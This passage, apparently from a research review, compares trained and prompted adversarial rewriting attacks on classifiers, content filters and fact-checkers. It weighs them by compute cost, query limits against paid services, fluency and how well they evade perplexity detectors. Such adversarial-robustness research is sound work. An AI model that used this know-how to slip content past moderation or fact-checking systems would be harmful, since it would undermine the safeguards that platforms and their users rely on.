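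Roth and colleagues' trained generator is far cheaper per text, once it has had its 4 to 64 hours of training. With Llama-3-70B, the full prompted attack used 0.117 processor-hours per text, so the same computing time would cover between 34 and about 550 texts. For more texts than that, the trained generator is cheaper. (The comparison is rough, because the processors differ.)

Prompting has a much larger advantage in the number of queries to the victim. The prompted attacks stopped after eight or ten rounds, while one pass of Roth and colleagues' training on film reviews takes about 163,000 queries. Bethany and colleagues rejected reinforcement learning because yes-or-no verdicts give too little information to learn from in ten queries. An attacker targeting a paid service with a query limit has little choice but to prompt a model or edit by hand.

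Prompted models also seem to write more fluently than trained ones. The successful rewrites of political claims had an average perplexity of 73 to 111, compared with 207 for the originals. A perplexity detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary texts missed at least 91% of the rewrites from Sultana and colleagues' full attack. Neither paper describes the stock endings and foreign words that Roth and colleagues' generator learned, probably because a prompted model has no training run in which to learn them. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies had people rate prompted and trained rewrites side by side.

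The trained and prompted attacks can't be compared on validity. Human judges found that 59% of the rewrites from Roth and colleagues' trained attack kept their label, and 72% of those from Kassem and Saad's, but there is no such figure for the prompted attacks on content filters and fact-checkers. Applying Roth and colleagues' own rules would not solve this, because they required an embedding similarity of at least 0.8, and GPT-4o's rewrites averaged between 0.46 and 0.65 on the four tasks where Sultana and colleagues measured it. Most of those rewrites would probably fail, including good ones such as the courteous billing note, which scored 0.29.

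The success rates can't be compared directly because the victims differ too much. Roth and colleagues attacked small classifiers that were trained on labelled examples of one task and returned their confidence. GPT-4o was not trained on the tasks and returned only a label. A fact-checking system can change its verdict because a reworded claim brings up different search results, even if it judges the evidence correctly. The injury classifier's threshold was a probability of 0.2%, whereas a two-class sentiment classifier changes its label at 50%. With a 50% threshold, the contractors would have needed far less than 13 minutes.
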